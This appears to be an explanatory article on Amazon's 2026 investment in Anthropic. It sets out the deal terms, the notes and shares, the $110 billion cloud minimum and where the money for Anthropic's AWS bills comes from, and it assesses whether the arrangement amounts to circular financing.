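# Amazon's Investment in Anthropic and the Circular Financing Debate

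## The April 2026 deal and the charge of circular financing

On 20 April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon's cloud business. Critics call this circular financing, because Amazon is giving money to a customer that will return at least some of it as payment for Amazon's services. These critics disagree, often without noticing, about what is wrong with the arrangement.

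### Amazon, Anthropic and the need for computing

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing power, data storage and databases to customers. It accounts for less than a quarter of Amazon's sales but well over half of its operating income. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reported AWS sales of $45.98 billion and operating income of $17.77 billion for July to September 2026, when Amazon's total sales were $201.94 billion. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion for the whole company. Anything that makes AWS look stronger than it is, or puts it at risk, therefore matters a great deal to Amazon's shareholders.

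Anthropic sells access to Claude to businesses, software developers and consumers. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its stockholders' returns, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. (An S-1 is the document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public.)

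A model like Claude is stored as an enormous set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as the model predicts text or attempts tasks. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but there are so many that a developer has to spread the work across huge numbers of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, also requires chips, because they must repeat the calculation for every fragment of every answer. A lab therefore pays for training before it has a product to sell, and then pays for inference in proportion to how much people use it.

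Amazon said in its announcement of the April deal that Project Rainier, a computing cluster it launched with Anthropic, has nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. Trainium is Amazon's line of AI chips, an alternative to the Nvidia processors that dominate the market. Anthropic said it uses more than one million Trainium2 chips in total.

### What the companies announced

Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion later, subject to "certain commercial milestones". Its later filings specify those conditions. Anthropic's spending commitment covers three generations of Trainium, from Trainium2 to Trainium4, and tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. In October, the S-1 put the commitment at no less than $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, a firmer figure than the one in the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic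 S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

In exchange Anthropic secured up to 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, measured by the electricity the sites can draw. That is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Nearly one gigawatt was due by the end of 2026. Anthropic said it needed the capacity quickly because of its growth. Its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and the extra traffic had made Claude slower and less reliable at peak hours.

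Amazon had its own reasons for the deal. It had struggled to interest people in its in-house AI models and wanted customers for its chips, Kachwala reported for Reuters that day in *Amazon to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic*. It also expected to make about $200 billion of capital expenditures (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers) in 2026, mostly for AI. A ten-year commitment from a fast-growing customer makes that spending easier to justify. Amazon's shares rose about 2.7% in after-hours trading.

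Amazon also bought its shares at a discount. The deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), while other investors were offering to buy in at more than $800 billion. That discount was part of what Amazon received for its $5 billion, separate from any cloud sales.

### Amazon's investments since 2023

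Amazon's investment in Anthropic was tied to Anthropic's business with Amazon before the April deal. Amazon announced a $4 billion investment in autumn 2023 and completed it the following March with a $2.75 billion payment. Anthropic agreed to make AWS its main cloud provider and to train its future models on Amazon's chips. Fortune (2024) saw these terms as a hint of how vulnerable Amazon had become in AI. Amazon later invested another $4 billion on similar terms. *AI Power Couple Recommits* noted that this left Amazon with a minority stake and no seat on Anthropic's board.

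Amazon paid the money more slowly than the headlines suggested. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 give the dates of the payments that make up the first $8 billion, and EconoTimes took the 2026 amounts from Amazon's second-quarter report. Amazon initially bought convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. In 2026 it bought nonvoting preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock if Anthropic is wound up.

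| When Amazon paid | Amount | What it bought | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2023 to fourth quarter of 2024 | $5.3 billion | Convertible notes | $5.3 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.3 billion | Convertible note | $6.6 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | Convertible note | $8.0 billion |
| April 2026 | $5 billion | Nonvoting preferred stock (Series G) | $13 billion |
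| Later in the second quarter of 2026 | $5 billion | Nonvoting preferred stock (Series H) | $18 billion |

The last payment came out of the $20 billion that Amazon had offered to invest later, leaving $15 billion available. If Anthropic draws all of it, Amazon will have invested $33 billion in total.

### How one dollar can appear three times

Suppose a cloud company pays $1 for a new share in an AI lab, and the lab spends that dollar on computing that costs the cloud company 60 cents to supply. The cloud company then records a $1 investment, $1 of revenue and 40 cents of profit, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. If stock market investors value the cloud company at 20 times its yearly profit and expect the lab to buy the same amount every year, the 40 cents supports $8 of market value. If the lab later sells a share to somebody else for $3, the cloud company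 may be able to write up its own share and report a further gain of $2.

No one has falsified anything here. In effect, the cloud company has traded 60 cents' worth of computing for a share in the lab. If the share is worth a dollar, that was a decent trade. If the lab fails, the cloud company has given the computing away, and the profit it reported came from its own money. The sale will recur only if the cloud company invests another dollar or the lab finds customers whose payments cover the bill. Once an outside customer pays the lab $1.50 for what it made with the computing, the arrangement has income that the cloud company did not supply.

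Amazon's investment can account for only part of Anthropic's spending at AWS. Even if Anthropic drew the full $25 billion and spent all of it there, the money would cover less than a quarter of a $110 billion commitment.

### Circular financing, vendor financing and round-tripping

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that spends money on the supplier's products. The term describes only the route the money takes, not the motive. Vendor financing is credit, equity or guarantees that a seller gives a buyer to help it buy the seller's products. Car makers, for example, routinely lend to car buyers.

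Vendor financing and circular financing overlap heavily but not completely. A seller that guarantees a buyer's bank loan is providing vendor financing, but it pays nothing unless the buyer defaults, so none of its own money comes back as orders. A supplier might also buy shares in a customer purely as an investment and leave it free to spend the cash anywhere. If the customer spends some of that cash with the supplier, the financing is circular even though the supplier didn't intend it to support sales. Amazon may be called an investor-supplier, a company that both owns part of a customer and sells to it, and the April deal fits both definitions.

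Round-tripping is much more serious. It means sending money out and back with no real exchange, so that a company can report it as revenue. If two firms pay each other $10 million for services neither wants, both report higher sales even though neither has gained a customer. Doing this to deceive investors is accounting fraud. The test is whether the buyer receives something it needs and uses. The facts in April already suggested that the deal was not round-tripping, since Anthropic was running over a million of Amazon's chips and its users were experiencing slowdowns because it didn't have enough of them.

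### First reactions

Much of the technology press immediately called the deal circular. TechCrunch's *Anthropic takes $5B from Amazon and pledges $100B in cloud spending* began, "Amazon has made another circular AI deal." The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* (2026) added that Anthropic would use the money to buy Amazon chips. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* described the same loop but explained more carefully that the $100 billion is a promise to buy services over ten years, and that no payment of that size changed hands.

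The cloud industry commentator Charles Fitzgerald had voiced a similar suspicion four months earlier, when news broke of talks between Amazon and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He told Fortune (2025) that the arrangement was "a fake deal" or, more politely, "a framework". Fitzgerald thought that OpenAI had promised its suppliers far more than it could pay, that Amazon's investment would help cover the gap, and that the actual purchases would be much smaller.

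Corey Quinn, a cloud cost specialist at the consultancy Duckbill, asked how much of Amazon's investment in Anthropic would take the form of AWS credits, which are vouchers that Anthropic could spend only on Amazon's own services. Malik (2026), in *AMZN Stock Extends Gains Overnight On Anthropic Boost*, collected this and other responses the next morning. Amazon answered much of the question within days, when it stated in its first-quarter report that Anthropic would issue notes or shares under the $20 billion facility "in exchange for cash" (Amazon, 2026).

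The deal's best-known defender was CNBC host Jim Cramer, who denied that it was circular (AllMind AI, *Jim Cramer Says 'This Is Not A Circular Deal'*). He argued that Amazon has computing capacity, that Anthropic has to pay for it, and that letting Amazon invest is part of the bargain. He said circular deals exist "to puff up earnings" and saw no sign of that here. Insider Monkey's *Jim Cramer Rubbished Circular AI Deals & Commented On These 18 Stocks* interpreted his argument to mean that such deals follow naturally from the way the AI industry is built.

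Cramer had been much harsher about the OpenAI talks in December. Javed (2025), in *Jim Cramer Highlights Amazon-OpenAI "Talks"*, quoted him mocking "Lazy Susan deals", after the revolving tray, and complaining that OpenAI's obligations far exceeded its ability to bring in cash. His two positions are consistent if the test is whether the customer can meet its obligations. But that is a judgment about Anthropic's finances, and Amazon is still funding a company that buys from it.

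Much of the dispute is about what "circular" means. Malik defined a circular deal as one that inflates growth figures "without real independent demand", which makes the accusation part of the definition, and Cramer used the word in much the same way. Anyone who accepts that usage must either condemn the deal or deny that it is circular. Under the neutral definition, one can agree that the deal is circular and then ask whether it does any harm.

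Others were more interested in the deal's commercial effects. Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum Group, saw it as a breakthrough for Trainium. One small investor on the trading forum Stocktwits was pleased that Amazon had locked in $100 billion of AWS revenue. Another wondered why Amazon's stock had fallen the month before over its AI spending but was now rising because it was spending more.

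### Three claims that critics run together

Critics who call the deal circular usually make at least one of three accusations: that AWS's revenue from Anthropic is not real, that the deal inflates profits and share prices, or that financial trouble at either company could spread to the other. Any of these could be true while the others are false, so evidence that settles one may not help settle the others.

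Whether AWS's revenue from Anthropic is real depends on what AWS delivers and how Anthropic uses it. According to Amazon's accounting notes, AWS records most revenue when customers use its services, so signing the $100 billion commitment added nothing to AWS sales that day. The charge of circular financing would be supported if chips sat idle, if Anthropic paid for capacity that never arrived, or if Anthropic had no money except Amazon's. The charge can be tested against contracts, usage and Anthropic's sources of cash, but not against share prices.

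Assessing the accusation about profits and valuations requires looking at Amazon's gains on its Anthropic stake, which are reported below operating income and are not part of AWS sales. The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* reported that about $16.8 billion of Amazon's pre-tax income in the first quarter of 2026 came from revaluing Anthropic. Amazon's net income that quarter was $30.3 billion. By the end of March, Fortune (2026) reported, Amazon's $8 billion investment was worth $74.2 billion on paper.

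In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) sees nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising start-up that is also its customer. Baker's main objection is to how the gains on that investment make Amazon's earnings look. Baker estimates that the rise in Anthropic's value supplied roughly half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026, and that Amazon's shares, which appear to trade at 21 times earnings, trade at closer to 40 times its earnings from operations. This objection would stand even if Anthropic used every chip it rents. Testing it requires knowing who set Anthropic's price and how accounting rules carry that price into Amazon's profit.

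Past accounts give only limited evidence about mutual exposure, because it concerns what might happen in the future. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, observed that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest equity investors as well as its largest revenue counterparties, and that a retreat by either would hurt Anthropic's sales and funding together. EconoTimes found in the S-1 that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces, where the providers' customers buy Claude.

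Amazon describes its maximum loss on such investments as generally limited to their value on its books plus any funding it has still to provide. That limit does not cover the data centers and chips that Amazon is buying to serve Anthropic. Xinhua reported that Amazon's free cash flow for the year to September 2026 was negative $42.4 billion, mainly because of AI infrastructure. Amazon's risk on this equipment depends on how much Anthropic must pay if its demand falls short, whether it would have the money, and whether Amazon could rent the same machines to someone else. Genuine demand does not protect Amazon from this risk, because the more computing Anthropic needs, the more Amazon builds for it and the more Amazon stands to lose if the need goes away.

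## What the contracts require of Amazon and Anthropic

Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Amazon has paid $10 billion of the $25 billion it offered in April 2026. It must provide the other $15 billion only if Anthropic asks for the money, and only after Amazon has delivered certain amounts of capacity.

The companies' obligations come from financing agreements, which cover the notes and shares that Amazon buys from Anthropic, and commercial agreements, which cover the services that the companies buy from each other. Anthropic published redacted versions of its financing agreements with AWS alongside its S-1 on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 documents attached to the filing and lists two office leases and a chip lease, but no cloud contract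 with AWS. Public information about the $110.0 billion therefore comes mainly from Anthropic's summary in the prospectus, the part of the S-1 meant for investors.

### The shares Amazon bought in 2026

Under the April agreement, Amazon bought preferred stock immediately and received an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds. Amazon has now used that option in full.

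Amazon made its first purchase at the price set in Anthropic's February Series G round. Bloomberg gives the valuation as $350 billion. Some accounts give $380 billion, which reflects the same price but includes the $30 billion the round raised.

Amazon's second purchase followed about five weeks later. On 28 May Anthropic announced its Series H round, which raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money. According to the announcement published by GIC, the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund that helped lead the round, the total included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. At the Series H valuation, $5 billion bought about 0.5% of Anthropic, compared with about 1.3% at the Series G valuation.

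AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) quotes Amazon's second-quarter report, in which Amazon deducts its Series H purchase from the $20 billion facility. Adding the $5 billion purchase to the $25 billion offered in April therefore counts it twice.

### The $15 billion that Amazon has yet to pay

The "commercial milestones" in April's announcement measure computing capacity, not Anthropic's sales. In *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner (2026) found in the S-1 that the remaining money becomes available in three steps of $5 billion each.

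Zinner writes that Anthropic has to meet the milestones, but Amazon wrote in its first-quarter report that money becomes available "as we reach certain delivery milestones of compute capacity". Amazon's version is more convincing because Amazon is a party to the agreement and builds and delivers the capacity. No money was available when the facility started. Once Amazon has delivered enough capacity to reach a milestone, Anthropic can choose whether to draw the next $5 billion in cash.

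Anthropic decides whether to draw on the facility, unlike the Series H investment, which was Amazon's choice. In its report, Amazon mentions no right to refuse funding if Anthropic's sales disappoint, whereas Google can defer some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon could postpone its payments by delivering capacity late, but that would also delay its own sales of that capacity, so it has little reason to do so.

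Rijo found that Anthropic had redacted the size of each capacity milestone that releases Amazon's money, along with several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the next $5 billion requires 100 megawatts or a full gigawatt, or whether Amazon has already delivered enough to release it. US securities rules let a company withhold contract details that it keeps private and considers immaterial to investors. Anthropic judged these details immaterial, but an investor trying to forecast Anthropic's cash might well disagree.

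Amazon's report also mentions no restriction on how Anthropic spends the cash. Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic, set much tighter terms. Anthropic can use Broadcom's notes only to cover its rent and never receives cash from them. Amazon hardly needs such a restriction, because Anthropic owes Amazon the cloud minimum anyway.

Anthropic has 30 months from its stock market listing to use the facility. It priced its IPO on 18 November 2026, so the deadline falls around May 2029. The listing itself did not oblige Amazon to pay anything. Under Amazon's agreement with OpenAI, however, an OpenAI listing would require Amazon, subject to some conditions, to buy whatever remained of a $35 billion share commitment.

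Anthropic does not appear to have drawn on the facility so far. By the end of June, Amazon had paid only for the original $8 billion of notes and the two share purchases. A draw between then and the IPO would have created new convertible notes, but the October S-1 and the final prospectus of 19 November both show $6.2 billion of principal on Amazon's notes. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists seven buyers in the share sale that Anthropic arranged for its suppliers at the IPO. They committed a combined $26.0 billion at the offering price, and Amazon was not among them. The paper's account of Amazon's holding after the IPO also includes no shares from a draw. Amazon's next annual report, due in early 2027, should show whether Anthropic has drawn anything since.

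### How Amazon owns 14.6% under a 12% cap

Amazon had disclosed by July that its stake in Anthropic was subject to an ownership cap, but AllMind noted in September that the percentage was still unknown. The cap is 12%, according to the S-1. Amazon can waive it, but Cape Fear Advisors found in the final prospectus that Amazon chose not to. Amazon still held 1.94 billion shares after the IPO, or 14.6% of those outstanding.

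The 12% most likely refers to a broader count that includes at least some of the stock options and other shares that Anthropic may have to issue later. Amazon's holding would be exactly 12% of 16.1 billion shares. That base is plausible because Cape Fear Advisors counts 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering, and 18.1 billion if Anthropic issues every further share that its plans and contracts allow. A broader count would also explain why any of Amazon's notes could convert at the IPO, since Amazon's preferred stock alone became about 1.64 billion common shares, already more than 12% of the shares outstanding.

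Without the cap, Amazon would own 23.6% of the company. Amazon's notes entitled it to 1.84 billion shares, but the cap left room for only 293 million. The remaining 1.55 billion stay as "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap.

More notes can convert under the cap when Anthropic issues new shares or Amazon sells some of its own. Making enough room through new shares alone would take a very long time. If the base is 16.1 billion shares, Anthropic would have to issue more than 11 billion more before all the notes could convert, increasing the number outstanding by more than two-thirds. Amazon is more likely to get the rest of its shares by selling some of its existing ones or waiving the cap.

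Amazon's shares give it little control over Anthropic because they are Class N stock, which carries no vote except where the law requires one. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally become Class A stock when the owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, who then has voting rights.

Now that Anthropic has listed, it must give Amazon common stock when it draws on the unused $15 billion, but only as far as the cap allows. Zinner reports that any amount the cap keeps from converting stays in interest-free notes. Since Amazon appears to be at its limit already, a $5 billion draw today would probably be an interest-free loan, at least until Amazon waived the cap or sold shares to make room. Such a loan would be closer to ordinary vendor financing than the April announcement of an "investment" suggested.

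### The interest-free notes and set-off

Parts of Amazon's original $8.0 billion of convertible notes became preferred stock in early 2025 and early 2026, leaving $6.2 billion of principal before the IPO. The notes pay no interest. An ordinary $6.2 billion loan at 5% would cost Anthropic about $310 million a year in interest.

Amazon gets its return from the shares. The notes convert at about $3.37 a share, while new investors paid $83 at the IPO. As long as Anthropic is worth anywhere close to its present value, Amazon will want shares rather than repayment.

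The notes that converted at the IPO had about $1.0 billion of principal, which leaves about $5.2 billion in rollover notes. These give Amazon some protection if Anthropic's share price collapses, because they convert at the lowest of $3.37, the IPO price and a ten-day average of the market price. At $2 a share, for example, the $5.2 billion would convert into 2.6 billion shares instead of 1.55 billion, if the cap allowed it.

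Anthropic must repay any notes that have not converted by maturity. It can pay cash, or Amazon can choose set-off, which means cancelling the debt against money Amazon owes Anthropic. Amazon offers Claude to its cloud customers through Bedrock, its service for using AI models, and Zinner notes that Amazon also buys Anthropic's models for its own use or products.

Suppose that when the notes mature, Anthropic owes Amazon $5.2 billion of principal and Amazon owes Anthropic $6 billion under the commercial agreements that set-off covers. Amazon could keep $5.2 billion and send Anthropic the remaining $0.8 billion. Anthropic would have repaid the loan without transferring any cash, but it would have $5.2 billion less income to spend on salaries or computing.

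Set-off reduces what Amazon pays Anthropic. It does not reduce Anthropic's cloud bill, and Anthropic would still owe the full $110.0 billion minimum.

This right would mostly benefit Amazon if Anthropic were in financial trouble. A lender to a company that is short of cash usually has to wait with the other creditors, but Amazon could keep money it owed Anthropic. In a US bankruptcy, it would first need the court's permission. The right covers only certain commercial agreements, so its value depends on how much Amazon owes under them when the notes mature.

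### Anthropic's $110.0 billion minimum

According to the S-1, Anthropic must pay AWS at least $110.0 billion "regardless of actual usage". When Anthropic committed "more than $100 billion" in April, outsiders couldn't tell whether this was the least it had to pay or the most it might buy. Zinner had left the same question open about AI labs' commitments in general. The AWS minimum was unchanged in the amended S-1 of 2 November, although Anthropic's minimum with Google had risen.

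If Anthropic buys less than the minimum over the ten years, it must pay Amazon the difference, called a true-up, and gets no computing for that payment. For example, if it buys only $80 billion of services, it owes another $30 billion.

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that the minimum averages about $11 billion a year, though the actual bills will probably be uneven because Amazon is delivering the capacity in stages. Neither Sean nor Zinner reports any yearly minimums. If Amazon adds up the spending only at the end of the contract, Anthropic can offset low spending in one year with higher spending in another. If there are yearly minimums, a single year of low spending could trigger a payment even if Anthropic went on to spend far more than $110.0 billion in total.

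Zinner adds that the true-up is subject to "certain adjustments and exceptions" but does not identify them. The most important unknown is what happens if Amazon delivers late. Anthropic owes the money regardless of how much capacity it uses, but it may not owe all of it if Amazon fails to deliver that capacity. Its contract with Microsoft lets it cancel capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver, but the accounts of the AWS contract describe no such right.

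Sean argues that all three cloud companies must deliver capacity before they are paid. This makes commercial sense, since Anthropic is unlikely to have agreed to pay for data centers that Amazon never built. One of the unspecified exceptions may well cover that case. But Sean's explicit evidence comes from the Microsoft contract, so the claim remains an assumption for Amazon.

Anthropic can end the AWS agreement only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to cure it. A material breach is a failure serious enough to deprive the other side of much of what it bargained for, and curing it means fixing it within the time allowed. Neither a fall in demand for Claude nor a cheaper chip from a rival supplier would qualify. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, which provides it with Nvidia chips, are much easier to exit. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company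 can cancel them on 90 days' notice.

Amazon also has obligations under the cloud agreement. It said in its first-quarter report that the amended agreement includes "contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips". These terms could matter a great deal to Anthropic, which committed to Trainium4 while it was still waiting for Trainium3 to arrive in large numbers. For generations after Trainium4, it has only an option to buy. If the chips fell well short of what Amazon had promised, Anthropic might have a claim, and a bad enough shortfall might count as a material breach. The report does not give the required performance or the remedies, so it is hard to judge how much protection Anthropic has.

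Amazon has to deliver capacity under the cloud agreement before Anthropic can draw the remaining $15 billion in financing. Anthropic still owes the $110.0 billion minimum even if it takes no more money from Amazon.

### Money paid, promised and owed

By early June, Amazon had paid $10 billion of April's $25 billion, with $15 billion still to come. Treating the full amount as already paid overstates Amazon's payments, but some accounts have understated them. In early June, Fortune counted $5 billion invested since March and up to $20 billion still to come, although the Series H announcement a week earlier had included Amazon's second $5 billion.

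The table gives the position in early December 2026. The $110.0 billion includes whatever Anthropic has already spent toward the minimum since May.

| Status | Date or period | Who pays | Amount | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid | Third quarter of 2023 to fourth quarter of 2025 | Amazon | $8.0 billion | Convertible notes, some of which have become shares |
| Paid | April 2026 | Amazon | $5.0 billion | Series G preferred stock |
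| Paid | Second quarter of 2026, after the April purchase | Amazon | $5.0 billion | Series H preferred stock |
| Conditionally promised | Until about May 2029 | Amazon | Up to $15.0 billion | Three steps of $5 billion; Amazon must first deliver capacity and Anthropic must choose to draw |
| Owed | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic | At least $110.0 billion | Due regardless of usage, with a true-up; exit only for Amazon's uncured material breach |
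| Owed unless converted | When the notes mature | Anthropic | About $5.2 billion | Interest-free principal, repayable in cash or, if Amazon chooses, by set-off |

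## Where the money for Anthropic's AWS bills comes from

Anthropic's customers now pay it more than enough to cover its computing costs, including its AWS bills. In 2024, their payments would have covered less than a third of the AWS bill, while Amazon's investment could have covered all of it. The charge of circular financing therefore fits the early years of the partnership much better than the April 2026 deal.

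### How far Amazon's money would stretch

The $25 billion that Amazon offered in April equals about 23% of Anthropic's $110 billion minimum, and the $10 billion that Amazon has paid so far equals about 9%. Anthropic has to find the remaining $85 billion to $100 billion elsewhere, and more if it buys more than the minimum.

Both percentages are upper limits because they assume that Anthropic spends every dollar from Amazon at AWS, although it also pays staff and other cloud suppliers. Amazon's earlier $8 billion doesn't belong in the calculation, since Amazon paid it before the new contract began and Anthropic had AWS bills in those years too.

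A share of the ten-year total is a poor guide to any particular year, however. Amazon paid its $10 billion within a few weeks in the spring of 2026, while Anthropic will pay the $110 billion minimum over a decade, an average of $11 billion a year. If those payments were even, $10 billion would cover about eleven months of them.

Anthropic's payments to AWS will probably be uneven, rising as new data centers open, because Amazon can't charge it for using chips that haven't been installed. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that AWS had well over a gigawatt of data center capacity in the final stages of construction for Anthropic.

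Suppose Anthropic spends $6.5 billion in the first year of the contract and $1 billion more each year after that, for a total of $110 billion over ten years. Amazon's $10 billion would then cover almost eighteen months, compared with eleven if spending were even, and the full $25 billion would cover more than three years instead of a little over two. A critic looking only at 2026 and 2027 could fairly say that Amazon had provided enough cash to pay most of the bill, even though that cash would cover only a small share of the whole contract.

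Amazon's money could also cover a shorter period than the average suggests if Anthropic uses much more than the minimum. Sean and Zinner, who both worked from Anthropic's filings, give its computing costs only as a total for all suppliers. The AWS bill can't exceed that total, which was $9.9 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that $5.0 billion of that quarter's spending went on compute under short-term commitments.

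The AWS contract runs for ten years, so the AWS bill is most likely part of the other $4.9 billion, which also includes payments to Google and any other long-term suppliers. Even if AWS received all of it, Amazon's $10 billion would last about six months. It would probably last longer, but outsiders can't say how much longer.

### AWS bills before the April deal

The most detailed figures for Anthropic's payments to AWS come from a leak. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron published the monthly bills from January 2024 to September 2025 in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge of the billing. The amounts are cash payments after any discounts or credits. They rose from $52.9 million in January 2024 to $518.9 million in September 2025. Anthropic paid about $1.36 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months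 of 2025.

Zitron estimated Anthropic's revenue from press reports, and the estimates for July to September 2025 add up to about $1.42 billion. Anthropic's amended IPO filing (S-1) gives $1.38 billion, so the estimates were close for at least that quarter. The figures for the AWS bills still rest on anonymous sources. If they are also right, AWS alone cost Anthropic 89 cents for every dollar of revenue that quarter.

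Reuters obtained Anthropic's draft prospectus in September 2026. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙's Chinese account of the Reuters report, puts Anthropic's full-year 2025 revenue at almost $4.6 billion, roughly twelve times the 2024 figure, which implies about $0.4 billion for 2024.

| Period | Amazon's investment | AWS bill | Anthropic's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2023 to end of 2024 | $5.3 billion | $1.36 billion (2024 only) | About $0.4 billion (2024 only) |
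| January to September 2025 | $1.3 billion | $2.66 billion | About $2.55 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $10.0 billion | Unknown, but compute from all suppliers cost about $18.8 billion | $33.2 billion |

Amazon invested $6.6 billion in Anthropic between late 2023 and September 2025, while the AWS bills that Zitron reported total $4.0 billion. Bills from 2023 are missing from his total, but they can't have been large if Anthropic was paying only $53 million a month in January 2024. Amazon's cash could have paid every AWS bill in that period and left Anthropic with more than $2 billion.

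These figures have one serious gap, because they may leave out a large payment to Amazon. Zitron cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic used up $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, more than half of it on a one-off payment for access to data centers. Zitron didn't know who received that payment. If it went to Amazon and the monthly bills don't include it, AWS received at least $4.2 billion from Anthropic that year. That minimum is still less than the $5.3 billion Amazon had invested by then.

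The leaked bills also suggest that the first-year figure of $6.5 billion in the example above is too low. In September 2025, Anthropic was already paying AWS at a rate of $6.2 billion a year, and its revenue has since grown about twelvefold.

### What customers pay now

Zinner found in the S-1 that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later, they cost 55% of revenue. Anthropic attributes the change to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to buy.

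Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Over the nine months, it had $33.2 billion of revenue and spent about $18.8 billion on computing from all its suppliers, which left $14.4 billion for salaries and everything else.

That wasn't quite enough to produce a profit, and Anthropic's operating losses for the nine months totaled about $1.3 billion. But its third-quarter costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion, so at least in those six months, Anthropic was no longer using up investors' money to pay for computing.

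The third quarter was weaker because computing costs rose about 77% from the previous quarter while revenue rose 47%. Computing took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from about 48 cents. A large part of the reason was the short-term compute, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A few more quarters like that would make Anthropic dependent on its reserves again.

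On 30 September Anthropic held $131.9 billion in reserves, made up of $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, before it received any money from its IPO. It could also borrow $14.8 billion under an unused credit line. Three months earlier it already had larger cash reserves than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). The $131.9 billion is more than the entire AWS minimum, although Anthropic has much larger commitments to other suppliers.

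Most of this money came from investors. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. On those figures, Anthropic had spent only about $10 billion more than it earned over its whole history. Amazon's $18 billion is about 13% of the amount raised.

Rijo reports that in the year to the end of September, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue, and about 250 of them each brought in more than $10 million. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

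This is strong evidence of demand from outside Amazon, but weaker evidence of demand over the next ten years. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that most of its large customers have no long-term contract and can reduce their spending at any time. If they did, Anthropic would still have to pay its AWS minimum.

### Claude sales through Amazon Bedrock

Amazon also sends money to Anthropic as a reseller, because it collects the payment when an AWS customer buys Claude through Bedrock. In April, Anthropic said more than 100,000 customers were building with Claude on AWS.

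Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their clouds. Together, all these marketplaces brought in 48% of first-half revenue, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. El Folio's *Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus, puts the share at 44% for the nine months to September, so it must have been around 40% in the third quarter. Marketplace sales still grew in dollars, with about $6.8 billion in the third quarter compared with about $7.8 billion in the whole first half. None of these figures separates Amazon's sales from those of the other clouds.

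Amazon and Google charge Anthropic for sales made through their marketplaces. In 2025 Anthropic made about $2.16 billion of sales this way and paid about $351 million in fees, which Reuters calculated as 16 cents per dollar of sales.

Suppose a hospital pays Amazon $100 to use Claude through Bedrock. If Amazon charges the 2025 average, it keeps $16 and passes $84 to Anthropic. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $58 of every $100 of revenue on computing. Suppose half of that goes to AWS. Amazon then receives another $29, which brings its total to $45. Other computing suppliers receive $29, and Anthropic has $26 left for staff and other costs. (The half is only an assumption, as is the idea that Anthropic pays for the computing behind Bedrock sales in the same way as for its other sales.)

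Amazon collected the $84 from the hospital and passed it to Anthropic, which paid $29 back. Those two payments look like circular financing only if you leave out the hospital, which supplied the money. The hospital can buy again next month without Amazon investing any more in Anthropic.

Bedrock does make Anthropic more dependent on Amazon in other ways. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. A dispute with either company could leave Anthropic waiting for cash that its customers had already paid. The cloud providers can also see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, even though they compete with it in AI.

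#### Gross and net revenue

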